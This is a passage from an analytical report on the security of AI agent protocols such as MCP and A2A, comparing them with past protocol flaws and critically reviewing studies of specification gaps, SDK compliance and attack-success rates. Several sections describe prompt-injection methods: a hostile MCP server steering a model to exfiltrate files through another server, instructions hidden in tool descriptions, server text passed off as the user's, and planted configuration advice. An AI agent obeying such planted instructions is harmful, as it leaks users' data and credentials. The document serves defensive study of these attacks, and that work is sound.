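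The pattern has now appeared in code written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents running 23 different models. The agents attempted 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common error was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

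Using different languages did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 pairs both failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387. Developers who have coding agents write an MCP SDK in six languages may therefore get less diversity than the number of languages suggests.

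These experiments probably understate the problem for security, because they used random inputs. A mistake that two programs share on one input in a million hardly affects their reliability, but an attacker who finds that input can send it to both programs as often as they like.

### Whether security can come after success

MCP became dominant before its security rules were settled, so it matters whether earlier standards managed to add security late. Thaler and Aboba studied this question for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on internet standards, in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, 2008). From case studies, they concluded that a protocol succeeds at first mainly because it meets a real need and people can adopt it one at a time. Freely available code also helps, but good technical design matters much less at that stage.

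Security becomes important later, when a protocol spreads far beyond its original purpose or scale and attracts attackers. Thaler and Aboba warn of "death by success", in which a protocol becomes so popular that attacks or growth bring it down. They found that an insecure protocol can survive this if its designers left room for changes. Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, WEP, was badly flawed, but engineers could replace it without abandoning Wi-Fi. Some early online games could not be changed in this way, and cheating ruined them. These are judgements from selected cases, not measurements, but MCP's early history fits them closely. It met a need, came with free SDKs, and let developers add one server at a time.

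MCP also leaves room for changes, as its July 2026 revision showed. But the Internet Architecture Board has cautioned that extensions can introduce security vulnerabilities. Heartbleed was one example, since the faulty code existed only to support an extension.

OAuth 2.0, the 2012 standard on which MCP bases its authorization, is the encouraging precedent. When a person lets an application use their account, the account provider sends the person's browser back to the application's web address with a credential. Stanley, in *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, lists careless checking of that address among the common early mistakes. If the provider accepts any address that resembles the registered one, an attacker may be able to have the credential sent to their own site. Other early designs exposed credentials where outsiders could read them.

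Over the following years, engineers responded by describing realistic attacks and a fix for each. In January 2025 they collected the results in RFC 9700, which requires providers to match the return address exactly, with a narrow exception for applications on a user's own device. It also forbids an old method in which people typed their password into the application. There were also profiles, which are stricter versions of the standard with fewer options, and certification tests that check whether a product follows a profile. Stanley thinks the tests were crucial because they let customers distinguish products that had been shown to behave safely from those whose makers merely said they supported OAuth.

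Universal Plug and Play (UPnP) lets devices on a home network find and control one another without any setup. For example, a games console can request that the router accept incoming connections from the internet, and the router usually does so without requiring a password. The designers assumed that everything on a home network could be trusted. Stanley describes how devices became reachable from outside the network, while manufacturers updated them unevenly and owners kept them for years. Careful organizations switched UPnP off or isolated it, but most other users left it as it was.

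Stanley gives no figures for either case, so the contrast explains how the two outcomes could arise but doesn't show how much safer OAuth became. He argues that OAuth's community made safe behaviour testable and enforceable, while UPnP's convenient defaults became entrenched before anyone could change them. It probably also helped that a large account provider can change its own servers overnight and refuse applications that don't comply, while nobody has that power over a router a family bought ten years ago.

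The companies behind the main MCP hosts can update their products and block connections to unsafe servers. But many MCP servers are small programs that somebody installed on a laptop or published once and forgot, and like old routers, they often don't get updated.

### How quickly the repairs came

KeyTrap, a protocol flaw, took much longer to patch than Heartbleed, a coding error, but far less time than most revisions of an internet standard. Google told the OpenSSL team about Heartbleed on 1 April 2014, and the team released a corrected version six days later, on 7 April. Heftrig and colleagues alerted the developers of DNS software to KeyTrap on 2 November 2023, and the developers scheduled their patches for late January and early February 2024, about three months later.

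The developers managed this by breaking the standard. All the patches limit how many checks a resolver will make, even though the rules tell it to continue. Getting the limits right took several attempts:

- Akamai, which makes one of the resolvers, first allowed 32 failed checks per lookup, so the researchers spread their attack over many lookups.
- BIND's developers allowed no failures at all. The researchers switched to a variant that overloads the resolver with a different calculation, and at ten requests per second the patched program lost more than 72% of ordinary queries.
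- Akamai then also limited the number of keys with the same tag, and the researchers got past that with signatures that were all valid.

Only a limit on the total number of checks, combined with the other limits, stopped every version of the attack. Even then, an attack could waste some of the resolver's processing time.

Having one standard helped with this work, because 31 specialists from the main vendors, operators and standards groups could coordinate in a single private channel. But the number of implementations made it harder, since each needed its own patch and the patches had their own bugs. One version of Knot's patch didn't work properly, and one version of BIND's crashed the program after about 70 seconds under attack.

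The response to Rapid Reset was also a joint effort. Akamai described working with other companies for several weeks before the disclosure. But attackers had found this flaw first, and Cloudflare had been fending them off since late August, about six weeks before most server operators heard of it. Operators had a fallback, since browsers can use the older HTTP/1.1 if a server switches HTTP/2 off. This is an advantage of having a second protocol for the same job. Resolver operators had a worse choice with KeyTrap, because switching DNSSEC off would have stopped the attack but exposed their users to forged answers.

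Developers could fix KeyTrap quickly in their own software because the standard required resolvers to do too much work, and each developer could make their resolver do less. The fix affected almost no legitimate sites, since only two of the million most popular domains had any keys with the same tag. A missing safeguard is harder to fix this way. For example, one developer could not independently add the missing check on the skills A2A agents advertise, because other agents would have to produce the attestations and be able to read them.

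Some sites also stay vulnerable long after a patch is released. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had fixed Heartbleed within a day. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after two months. That decline averages out to a half-life of about 30 days, but most of it came in the first two weeks, and then progress nearly stopped. The constant half-life that Geer took from Qualys's data would therefore have underestimated how long the slowest sites stayed vulnerable. Notifying operators sped up patching. Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of vulnerable servers in two waves, and those in the first wave patched at a rate 47% higher than those not yet contacted.

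### Where the comparison with agents is weak

These cases mostly compare implementations of one protocol, and none compares a world with one protocol to a world with several. The fallback to HTTP/1.1 comes closest. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a rival to MCP would make agents safer.

The older programs also followed fixed rules. When developers capped the number of checks a resolver could make, the cap applied every time. An agent may follow a planted instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next, whichever SDK or specification it uses. That also makes certification harder, since it is easier to test that a host asks for confirmation than that the model will never be tricked.

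The harm differs too. KeyTrap and Rapid Reset made services unavailable, and service could resume once the attack stopped. If an agent has sent a confidential file or paid a false invoice, a patch can't undo the damage. Heartbleed is a closer match, because an attacker could keep using a stolen private key after the site had fixed the bug, so site operators also needed to replace their keys and certificates. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, 73% installed the fix within about a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those kept the same private key. If a flaw in MCP leaked the credentials that agents use for email or bank accounts, replacing those credentials would be harder than updating the software.

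## Reading the specifications: flaws that every compliant agent inherits

Agent protocols are young, so researchers still have a chance to find missing rules, or bad ones like the one behind KeyTrap, before attackers do. Researchers tried to do this in two 2026 studies. One examined the A2A specification for harm that can happen even when everybody complies, and the other checked how much of the MCP specification the official SDKs implement.

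### Turning A2A's rules into a model

A specification is long and written in ordinary prose, and the rule that prevents a harm may be many pages away from the passage that seems to permit it. When Lotfi and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to find attacks in the A2A specification, it proposed nine. The researchers rejected them all, mostly because an existing rule blocked the attack.

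Their own method, A2ABreak, therefore converts the text into a formal model first. Language models make two passes over the specification, one to collect definitions and one to collect every sentence that contains a word such as MUST or SHOULD. After merging the results and checking them against the original text, the team had 929 statements. Most describe only data, such as the fields a message must contain. The other 283 describe how an exchange moves from one state to another, as when a task goes from submitted to working. The team removed duplicates from these and combined the rest into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions.

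A2ABreak then searches the map for places where a check seems to be missing. A candidate has to work even when agents fully comply with the specification, and has to defeat a security goal that the specification sets. Five runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and three of the authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They found one duplicate and four that existing rules already prevented, which left 11.

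The paper's precision of 73.3% is these eleven divided by the 15 distinct candidates. It measures how often the software was right before people corrected it, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the final eleven are wrong. The paper's F1 score of 84.6% is harder to accept. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. With P at 73.3%, F1 reaches 84.6% only if R is 100%, and nobody knows how many flaws A2A has. In a test on 14 older protocols, the method recovered 104 of the 108 states that experts had identified but only 210 of the 297 transitions, so it probably misses some flaws too. Outsiders might also reject some of the eleven, because the reviewers were judging their own method's results.

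One run costs about $41 in language model fees, and a person can check each finding in 15 minutes or less. That weakens one argument for a single protocol, that several protocols would have to share a limited number of reviewers. People still have to check the findings, but maintainers of a small protocol could afford such a review at every revision.

### Ownership, identity and skill

Some of the eleven flaws would only leave tasks unfinished. For example, A2A sets no time limit on a paused task. But the three that Lotfi and colleagues describe in detail could expose confidential data.

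One flaw concerns A2A's contexts, which group related tasks so that an agent can remember a customer's preferences or earlier approvals from one task to the next. A2A requires an agent to check a client's permission for tasks but not for contexts, which have no owner. An agent can therefore follow every rule and still use one customer's history to answer another customer who knows the context's identifier. The second customer's messages would also stay in that history and affect later answers.

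A developer can close this gap without a change to the specification, because an agent that records who opened each context and refuses everyone else breaks no A2A rule. The flaw therefore exists only where developers relied on the specification to list every necessary check. GitHub user amit-raut noticed the gap independently and proposed adding an ownership check to A2A's official Python SDK in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, rating the problem 8.6 out of 10 for severity. The proposal was still open in May 2026.

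No developer working alone can fix the loss of identity in a chain of agents. In A2A, each agent can identify only the agent or person that called it directly. Suppose a traveller gives a job to a planning agent, which passes the booking to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third. If the payment agent needs approval, its request goes back up the chain without any record of which agent made it or how many agents handled it. The traveller sees a request from the planning agent and has to decide whether to approve it without knowing which agent will use the permission.

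Ghumare explains that A2A recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because every agent in the chain can read whatever passes through it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can do this reliably unless the protocol identifies the agent that asked. They propose a signed token that names the original requester and the chain of agents. A draft submitted to the IETF, the main body for internet standards, suggests carrying similar tokens in A2A calls. However, it builds on a framework for chains inside one trusted domain, while A2A is largely meant for agents from different companies. Every agent in a chain would have to understand the same token, so a common protocol has an advantage here.

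Agents would also have to agree on how to verify each other's skills, because an Agent Card's owner can currently invent them. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent parties sign statements about particular skills, and that clients accept only signers they have chosen in advance. This would make somebody accountable for the claim, though it couldn't guarantee how the agent behaves later. Another obstacle, according to AGNTCY, is that an A2A message has no field for the skill the client wants, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. An MCP call contains the tool's name, so a company can block a particular tool, but an A2A message has no skill name for a similar filter to match.

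Lotfi and colleagues tested these three gaps with model-checking software, which searches a simplified model of the protocol for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. The software found such a sequence for each gap, and adding the missing safeguard removed it. These results support the logic of the findings, but they don't show how much the flaws matter in practice, because the team didn't attack a running agent. The harm depends on how often outsiders learn context identifiers, what data the contexts hold and how many developers already check ownership, and nobody can learn this from the specification. The team lists reproducing the flaws in simulated agents as future work.

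### How A2A's maintainers have responded

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about the two flaws they considered most severe, the unowned contexts and the lost identity. The project's Technical Steering Committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. The researchers give no details of the reply.

The working draft of the A2A specification does not define what an authorization covers. AGNTCY reports that the draft requires the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension to define it. The draft also forbids agents to assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages in the same task. AGNTCY, whose own identity software would fill part of this gap, says the maintainers left it deliberately.

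Whether a gap like this is a flaw depends on what one expects from a protocol. Lotfi and colleagues don't count a safeguard as deliberately excluded when the specification only vaguely leaves it to developers. A defender of A2A could answer that companies' permission systems differ so much that a single definition would suit few of them. The designers' intention hardly matters to users, since a compliant agent may lack the safeguard either way. But it does affect how likely the gap is to be fixed, because maintainers have less reason to fill a gap they left on purpose.

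Meanwhile, developers of the official SDKs have been adding permission checks for tasks. The Java SDK gained them in version 1.1.0, but a client could still discover that other people's tasks existed by mentioning them in a request. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* announced a fix in August 2026. The Java documentation, A2A Project's *A2A Server*, still describes task authorization as an optional step that the developer has to program. The Go SDK added a check to separate customers who share a server, according to NewReleases' *a2aproject/a2a-go v2.4.0*.

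These changes all apply to tasks, and none gives contexts an owner. A2A already had a binding rule for tasks, so the changes fix code that did not yet follow the specification.

A corrected specification would also take time to reach every agent. The SDKs still support version 0.3, which predates the first stable release, and a server assumes that version when a request doesn't name one (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The unowned contexts that amit-raut reported were in an SDK for version 0.3.

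### A rule that went missing from MCP

MCP acquired a similar gap in July 2026. Its new Tasks extension lets a client start a long job on a server, receive an identifier and collect the result later. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the security company Mindgard, reports that the extension does not require the server to check who is asking for the result. The accepted proposal for the extension did require this, as a MUST, and the published text repeats the proposal's other three security points word for word.

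Mindgard thinks somebody accidentally dropped the rule while preparing the text, and has reported the omission to the maintainers. The maintainers already knew about the rule, because MCP's conformance suite lists it among those that a test can't check from outside.

A broader MCP rule requires servers to ensure that unauthorized parties receive no data. Mindgard reads it as requiring a check that an access token was meant for the server receiving it, which doesn't determine which users may see which tasks. Someone could read the rule more widely, but none of the six steps in the extension's developer guide checks who owns the task, so a developer could easily miss the obligation.

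Two weeks before the extension came out, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government catalogue of vulnerabilities, described the same weakness in MCP's official Python SDK. The SDK's default code for an earlier, experimental form of tasks didn't record who had created each one, so any connected client could read or cancel other clients' tasks. The SDK's developers fixed this in version 1.27.2, which protects servers that use the updated SDK. But because the rule is still missing, anyone who writes a new implementation can repeat the mistake and still comply.

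A2A already has the rule that MCP's extension lacks. It even requires agents to give the same answer when a task doesn't exist as when the client isn't allowed to see it, so that clients can't find out whether other people's tasks exist. Now that the two projects share a foundation, MCP's maintainers could copy this.

The comparison is mixed evidence on whether protocol diversity improves safety. Both groups of designers failed to protect an identifier that outlasts a single request, much as Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes in the same parts of a problem. But the identifiers were different, so the same attack wouldn't work on both protocols.

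### How much of MCP is binding

A rule in the specification protects users only once developers implement it. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 version of MCP and checked whether each of the ten official SDKs implemented them. Only 59 clauses, or 21.5%, are MUST rules that always apply. Another 78 are MUST rules that apply under some condition, such as when using a particular kind of connection, and 138 are recommendations or options.

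Yang and colleagues treat all but the 59 rules as optional, because a developer can avoid a conditional rule by not meeting its condition. This makes MCP look less strict than it is. A rule that applies only to remote servers still binds every remote server, and counting conditional rules as binding raises the binding share to 49.8%.

Yang and colleagues compared SDKs in ten programming languages by converting each one into a list of its functions and the conditions under which the code calls them. They then used a language model to find the parts relevant to each clause and judge whether the SDK implemented it. This method found 1,270 omissions in 2,750 checks. The table shows the share of clauses missing from each SDK, calculated from the paper's counts.

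| SDK | Unconditional MUST clauses omitted (of 59) | Other clauses omitted (of 216) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 31% | 29% |
| TypeScript | 34% | 29% |
| Python | 29% | 35% |
| C# | 37% | 35% |
| Java | 41% | 38% |
| Rust | 44% | 42% |
| Kotlin | 61% | 51% |
| Ruby | 59% | 61% |
| Swift | 59% | 63% |
| PHP | 71% | 78% |
| All ten | 47% | 46% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers tend to follow the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones. Their raw numbers seem to agree, with 995 optional clauses omitted and only 275 mandatory ones. But MCP has almost four times as many optional clauses, and the developers omitted both kinds at practically the same rate. The choice of SDK made far more difference than the word MUST. (The counts for PHP add up to nine more than 275, but correcting them wouldn't change the pattern.)

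The total is fairly reliable. Three experts checked 400 of the model's verdicts, with 20 reported omissions and 20 reported implementations from each SDK. They found that 14% of the reported omissions were false alarms and that 13.5% of the clauses marked as implemented were actually missing. These errors nearly cancel out, and the corrected total is about 1,300. Individual verdicts are less certain, especially for Python, where 7 of the 20 sampled omissions were false alarms. Some clauses, such as the recommendation to show confirmation prompts, may be the host application's job, so an SDK can lack them without being defective.

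### One optional notice in two SDKs

Such differences arise, for example, in how SDKs handle notices about changed tools. A server that has declared support for these notices SHOULD send one to the client when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sends the notice automatically when a developer updates a tool. In the Python SDK, adding a tool doesn't send the notice, so the developer has to remember to call a separate function.

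If the developer forgets to implement the change notice, a host that relies on it won't know that a tool's description has changed since the user saw it. The next time the host fetches the tool list, it passes the new description to the model without any alert. Two servers can therefore offer the same tools under the same version of MCP while only one warns the host of changes.

Yang and colleagues regard the notice as a guardrail against malicious servers, but it is a weak one because the server itself has to send it, and whoever runs a malicious server can leave it out whichever SDK they use. The notice is more useful with an honest server, where it keeps hosts up to date and might reveal a change that an intruder made. A host gets better protection by comparing each new list of tools with the one the user approved, a check that doesn't depend on the server's cooperation.

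### From 1,270 omissions to 1,265 "potential risks"

Yang and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each omission would let an attacker control a message's content or timing. The model classified 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions (99.6%) as potential risks by this test.

The method's second step gives little information because almost any missing clause will qualify. Most clauses in a protocol govern what a program sends or when it sends it. Yang and colleagues measured how accurately their method found omissions, but not how accurate this second step was.

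Two problems in the Python SDK show how much the risks can vary. In one, the client didn't check that an access token came from the right source before sending it to a server. The maintainers gave that report their highest priority. In the other, users couldn't set how often programs send each other "ping" messages to test the connection. The maintainers accepted that report too, but gave it a much lower priority.

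The team reported 26 problems, and maintainers acknowledged 20 (77%). The paper describes the 26 as a random sample, but 20 of the 26 concerned the Python SDK, which had only 7% of the omissions and the highest rate of false alarms. The 77% rate therefore can't be applied to the other 1,200 or so omissions. The six unacknowledged reports aren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers closed five of them as duplicates of work already planned on conformance tests.

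To avoid helping attackers, Yang and colleagues left the method of attack out of their public reports and described only the missing clause. A maintainer who marked such a report "ready for work" was agreeing that the clause was missing, but may have had no view on whether the gap was dangerous. Only three reports went through MCP's private security channel. The security team confirmed all three, but it responded to the one about tool changes by saying that servers should declare the notice "as a best practice".

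*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) also started from the MCP specification but applied a stricter filter, keeping a threat only if there was documented evidence that someone had carried it out successfully, in a laboratory or in real use. It lists 38 categories of threat. That count can't be compared directly with the 1,265 omissions, because one category can cover many omissions.

### Whether stricter rules would help

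Yang and colleagues propose turning a few important recommendations into MUST rules. They attribute MCP's looseness to the need for compatibility, since an agent whose tools never change shouldn't have to implement a notice about changes. But MCP could avoid that problem with a conditional rule that requires the notice only from servers whose tools do change.

Stricter wording may not matter much, since the SDKs omitted mandatory clauses as often as optional ones. A2A's rule on tasks is binding, yet its Java SDK initially lacked the checks. A stricter rule gives testers and customers something definite to demand, but someone still has to write and verify the code.

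Strict rules also carry a risk, because careful developers will implement even a mistaken rule, as they did with KeyTrap. The gaps in A2A and in MCP's Tasks extension are less severe in this respect, because where a rule is missing, developers are free to do more than the specification requires.

Optional rules, and mandatory ones that developers ignore, cause a different problem by making implementations of the same protocol vary. This isn't the kind of diversity Geer wanted. A host may connect to servers built with any of the ten SDKs, and it usually can't tell which one a server uses. So it can rely only on the safeguards that all ten provide, and has to supply the rest itself.

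## Experiments: how much the protocol itself changes attack success

A gap in a specification matters only if it helps an attacker, and experiments can measure whether it does. The most direct way is to attack two versions of an agent with the same hostile text, where both have the same tools but only one uses them through MCP. If the versions are otherwise identical, any difference in attack success rate comes from the protocol.

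### The same tools with and without MCP

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 attack scenarios this way. They adapted 710 of them from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two collections of attacks on agents, and wrote the other 137 to exploit features of MCP. Four of their five MCP servers did ordinary work with files, code, databases and Slack messages, and the fifth was hostile. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In the version without MCP, the models called the same tools directly as functions, with the same prompts and an artificial delay to match MCP's.

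Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% of the time with it. The table shows these rates by type of attack and adds the results for AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that Maloyan and Namiot designed in response.

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in data that a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Hostile text in a tool's reply | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
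| Text from one server that misuses another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The success rate rose most for attacks that cross from one server to another. MCP servers are isolated from each other, but the model receives replies from all of them in one conversation. A hostile weather server could send a reply that instructs the model to open a private file through the file server and include the file's contents in its next request to the weather server.

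Sampling is an MCP feature, since deprecated, that lets a server ask the host's model to complete text. The server could label its own text as the user's, and none of the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed users which text came from the server. Attacks through sampling succeeded 58.3% of the time against Claude and 72.1% against Llama.

### One hostile server among several

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of servers connected to an agent, with one of them always under the attacker's control. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five, the attack spread to the other servers' operations 72.4% of the time.

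That is a problem for a protocol whose main attraction is that people can easily add servers. But the researchers didn't repeat the series with direct function calls, so an agent with many hand-connected tools might show the same rise.

A host can limit the spread by controlling what passes between servers, but agents then complete fewer tasks. With no isolation, which is MCP's default, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. When users had to approve each flow of data between servers, attack success fell to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Blocking every such flow cut attack success to 8.7%, but agents then completed only 61.8% of tasks, because many legitimate jobs need two servers. For example, an agent may have to read a settings file before it can query a database.

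Asking for approval is therefore the better trade-off. It lowers attack success by about 30 points and task completion by 7. Moving from approval to a complete ban lowers attack success by another 23 points but task completion by almost 26. Simply telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered attack success only to 47.2%.

### A shared repair

AttestMCP builds such controls into the protocol. Each server needs a certificate that lists what it may do, signed by a platform company such as Anthropic. Every message carries a code that proves which server sent it and a one-time number that stops an attacker from sending it again. Hosts must label sampling requests as coming from a server, and users must approve any transfer of data between servers. These controls add about 8 milliseconds to a message at first and 2 once the host has stored the certificate,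 which is trivial next to the half second or more a model takes to answer.

MCP's rules left every agent in the test more exposed to attack than one with direct function calls, as critics of a monoculture would predict. But a single change to those rules, AttestMCP, cut overall attack success to 12.4%, below the rate for agents without MCP. This supports the case for a shared protocol.

If attack success falls in proportion to the share of servers that use AttestMCP, about 65% of servers would have to adopt it before MCP agents were as safe as the agents without MCP. The true threshold may be higher, because one unsigned server can misuse the others. AttestMCP's starting mode accepts unsigned servers with a warning, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that most users will stay in that mode if few servers adopt it.

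The 12.4% is also optimistic for other reasons. Maloyan and Namiot describe user approval as AttestMCP's default, and in their test, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded with user approval. Yet they report a rate of 8.7% for AttestMCP, the same as for blocking every flow. If AttestMCP's result came from blocking every flow, agents using it may have failed more than a third of their tasks, but the paper doesn't report their task completion. Substituting 31.7% for 8.7% would raise the simple average of the four AttestMCP rows from about 13% to 19%, which is still below the rate without MCP.

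The measurements assume that users read approval requests carefully, but real users may click "Allow" out of habit. Nobody tried to design attacks to get around AttestMCP. A certificate also can't stop an honest server from passing on hostile text.

### How far to trust the doubling

The paper's abstract reports that MCP raises attack success by "23–41%", but the rises in the table are 16.6, 23.7 and 41.6 percentage points. The abstract omits the smallest rise and presents percentage points as percentages. The 41.6-point rise, from 19.7% to 61.3%, more than triples the attack success rate.

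The overall success rates are also slightly inconsistent with the rates for individual attacks. Any mix of the four attacks that averages 52.8% under MCP would average at least 13.8% under AttestMCP, which is higher than the reported 12.4%. The discrepancy is small compared with the drop from 52.8%, but it makes the exact figures less trustworthy.

More seriously, the experiment doesn't explain why MCP would affect the model so much. The model receives tool replies as text in both versions. Maloyan and Namiot blame the missing boundaries between servers, but direct function calls don't separate tools either, unless a developer adds the separation. The paper doesn't explain how the version without MCP handled replies from several tools, so the difference could come at least partly from the particular software the researchers wrote.

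The models and the version of MCP that the paper analyses both date from 2024, so the rates may be quite different today. The paper also compares MCP with having no common protocol, rather than with a rival protocol. A rival that let people combine servers just as freely, with no boundaries between them, would probably have the same weakness.

### A comparison that favours MCP

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) also compared MCP with direct function calling in *Bridging AI and Software Security* and found MCP safer overall. Across 3,250 scenarios and seven models, attacks succeeded 62.59% of the time with MCP and 73.5% with function calling.

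The two experiments disagree less than these totals suggest, because Gasmi and colleagues included many attacks on ordinary software as well as on the model. Prompt injection and other attacks on the model succeeded more often with MCP (68.28% against 59%). Attacks on the surrounding software, such as altering the parameters of a call or inserting a fake tool, succeeded much less often with MCP (57% against 87.98%). The overall figures are roughly simple averages of the two categories, so the ranking depends on the mix of attacks. At these rates, MCP would have the higher overall success rate for attacks if more than about 77% of them targeted the model.

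MCP's advantage against software attacks came partly from making them harder to carry out. An attacker could insert a fake tool under function calling by intercepting requests to the model provider, but had to break into the server to do so under MCP. This protects a company that runs its own servers, but an attacker who publishes a malicious server for people to install doesn't need to break into anything.

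Some of the paper's details are unreliable. It reports that simple attacks succeeded 56% of the time with function calling and 60% with MCP, but a later comparison with other benchmarks gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. The hosting company also mattered. With function calling, attacks on the model succeeded 55.42% of the time on Microsoft's Azure and 63% on Amazon's AWS, a gap nearly as large as the one between function calling and MCP.

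The arrangements differed less when attacks had several steps. Five-step attacks succeeded 91–96% of the time in every arrangement. In such an attack, the attacker might switch off a safeguard, add a fake tool and then change a payment amount.

Both experiments found that MCP made attacks on the model more successful, by 9 points in one and 26 in the other. The finding that MCP increases attack success is more believable than either estimate of how much.

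### One protocol in three hosts

Another way to find out how much a protocol matters is to keep it the same and change the host. In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, an OpenAI host and the programming tool Cursor, running each attack 15 times per host. This is a different team from the one that counted missing clauses in MCP's SDKs.

In one experiment, a direct prompt injection never worked on Claude Desktop, worked 26.7% of the time on OpenAI's host and always worked on Cursor. All three used MCP, so the protocol can't explain the difference. The hosts also ran different models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the host.

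Nine of the 17 attacks, however, succeeded every time on all three hosts. They included tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, and two attacks on the connection. In one of these, the attacker sits between client and server and alters their messages. Yang, Gao and colleagues attribute the success of the connection attacks to a gap in the MCP specification, which leaves such protection to developers. On average, two add-on defences blocked only 17.9% and 28.9% of the attacks they were tested against.

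Nine attacks work everywhere, as one would expect in a monoculture, but the benchmark has no version without MCP, so it can't show that MCP is the cause. At least one of the nine would succeed whatever the specification required, because the researchers used a client with a known bug. Interception is also an old problem for all kinds of internet services.

### The software around the model

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested newer models and the whole agent harness, the software that manages a model's tools, extensions, memory and permissions. They didn't test MCP. They wrote 128 cases, each pairing a legitimate task with a hostile instruction in material the agent has to read, and ran them on OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. Four models ran on all three harnesses and two more ran only on OpenClaw, for a total of 14 combinations.

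Attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. The lowest rate was for GLM-5.2 on Nanobot, but the same model's rate on OpenClaw was 54.7%. That 42-point gap is larger than the one Maloyan and Namiot found between having and not having MCP. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the results, and its judgments matched automatic checks on 89.7% of a sample, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of harness. Averaged over the three harnesses, attack success ranged from 24% to 67% across the four shared models. Averaged over those models, it ranged from 33% to 55% across the harnesses. Bai and colleagues caution that the harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and handling of memory, so the results compare finished products and don't isolate the effect of any one feature.

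All three harnesses did worst at configuration, when the agent sets up connections, passwords or sharing rules. In one case, the user asks for a search index and a summary of three topics. A file that comes with the task recommends storing a secret token in plain text and sharing the index with the whole workspace, neither of which the agent needs to do to finish the job.

The harnesses ran the same models on the same cases, so their shared weakness doesn't necessarily mean that they share a faulty design. Any design that relies on these models to choose settings might have the same weakness. Bai and colleagues point out that the attacker usually changes one value inside an edit the user has already authorized, which makes the danger harder to notice. The configuration cases may also be harder than the others.

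Weak models are the more likely explanation, because the harnesses had quite different problems elsewhere. OpenClaw also did badly when installing extensions, for instance, and Nanobot when storing memories. A fairer test would add a harness that checks settings with fixed rules outside the model. If the same models then did much better, harness design would be more to blame. Having several protocols won't fix the problem if the models are the cause.

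The results also show that a model's own warnings often fail to prevent an attack. GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%. So in at least 46.9% of runs, the agent identified a risk and the attack still succeeded. A confirmation screen could stop some of these attacks, but only if it showed the unsafe value. A user who sees just "Update the index settings?" would probably approve, because they asked for that update.

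### Tests of rival protocols

None of these experiments compares MCP with another protocol for the same job. Researchers have tested rival protocols for communication between agents, where A2A has had more competition than MCP, but their tests don't settle which is safer.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared three protocols: A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which IBM merged into A2A, and CORAL, which handles payments through a blockchain. They gave A2A the worst score for exposure to attack, 12 points against 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL. But they rated A2A from earlier publications, without attacking it. For ACP, they wrote a simulation that deliberately checked only some of the digital signatures. CORAL was the only protocol they attacked on its official server.

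CORAL's low score also seems to understate its vulnerability. In all 50 trials, its server let an attacker using a wrong key or an invented identity listen to a conversation, although it rejected every altered message. Half of CORAL's 14 entries in the detailed results are theoretical, meaning the team couldn't test them. The ranking therefore reflects the different methods used for the three protocols as much as the protocols themselves.

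*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to equal conditions by running A2A, ACP, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and a decentralized protocol called Agora with the same models, prompts and workloads. In the security scenario, two AI doctors answered medical questions while the researchers attacked the connections with invalid certificates, weak encryption, replayed messages and eavesdropping. ANP and Agora offered all five protections the researchers looked for. A2A and ACP lacked two, secure transport and resistance to eavesdropping, which a developer would have to add.

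These results describe each protocol with its recommended or hardened settings, and Agora's depend on a configuration the researchers hardened themselves. The scenario also covers only the security of the connection. An encrypted message can still carry a prompt injection, and Du and colleagues didn't measure how often one succeeded.

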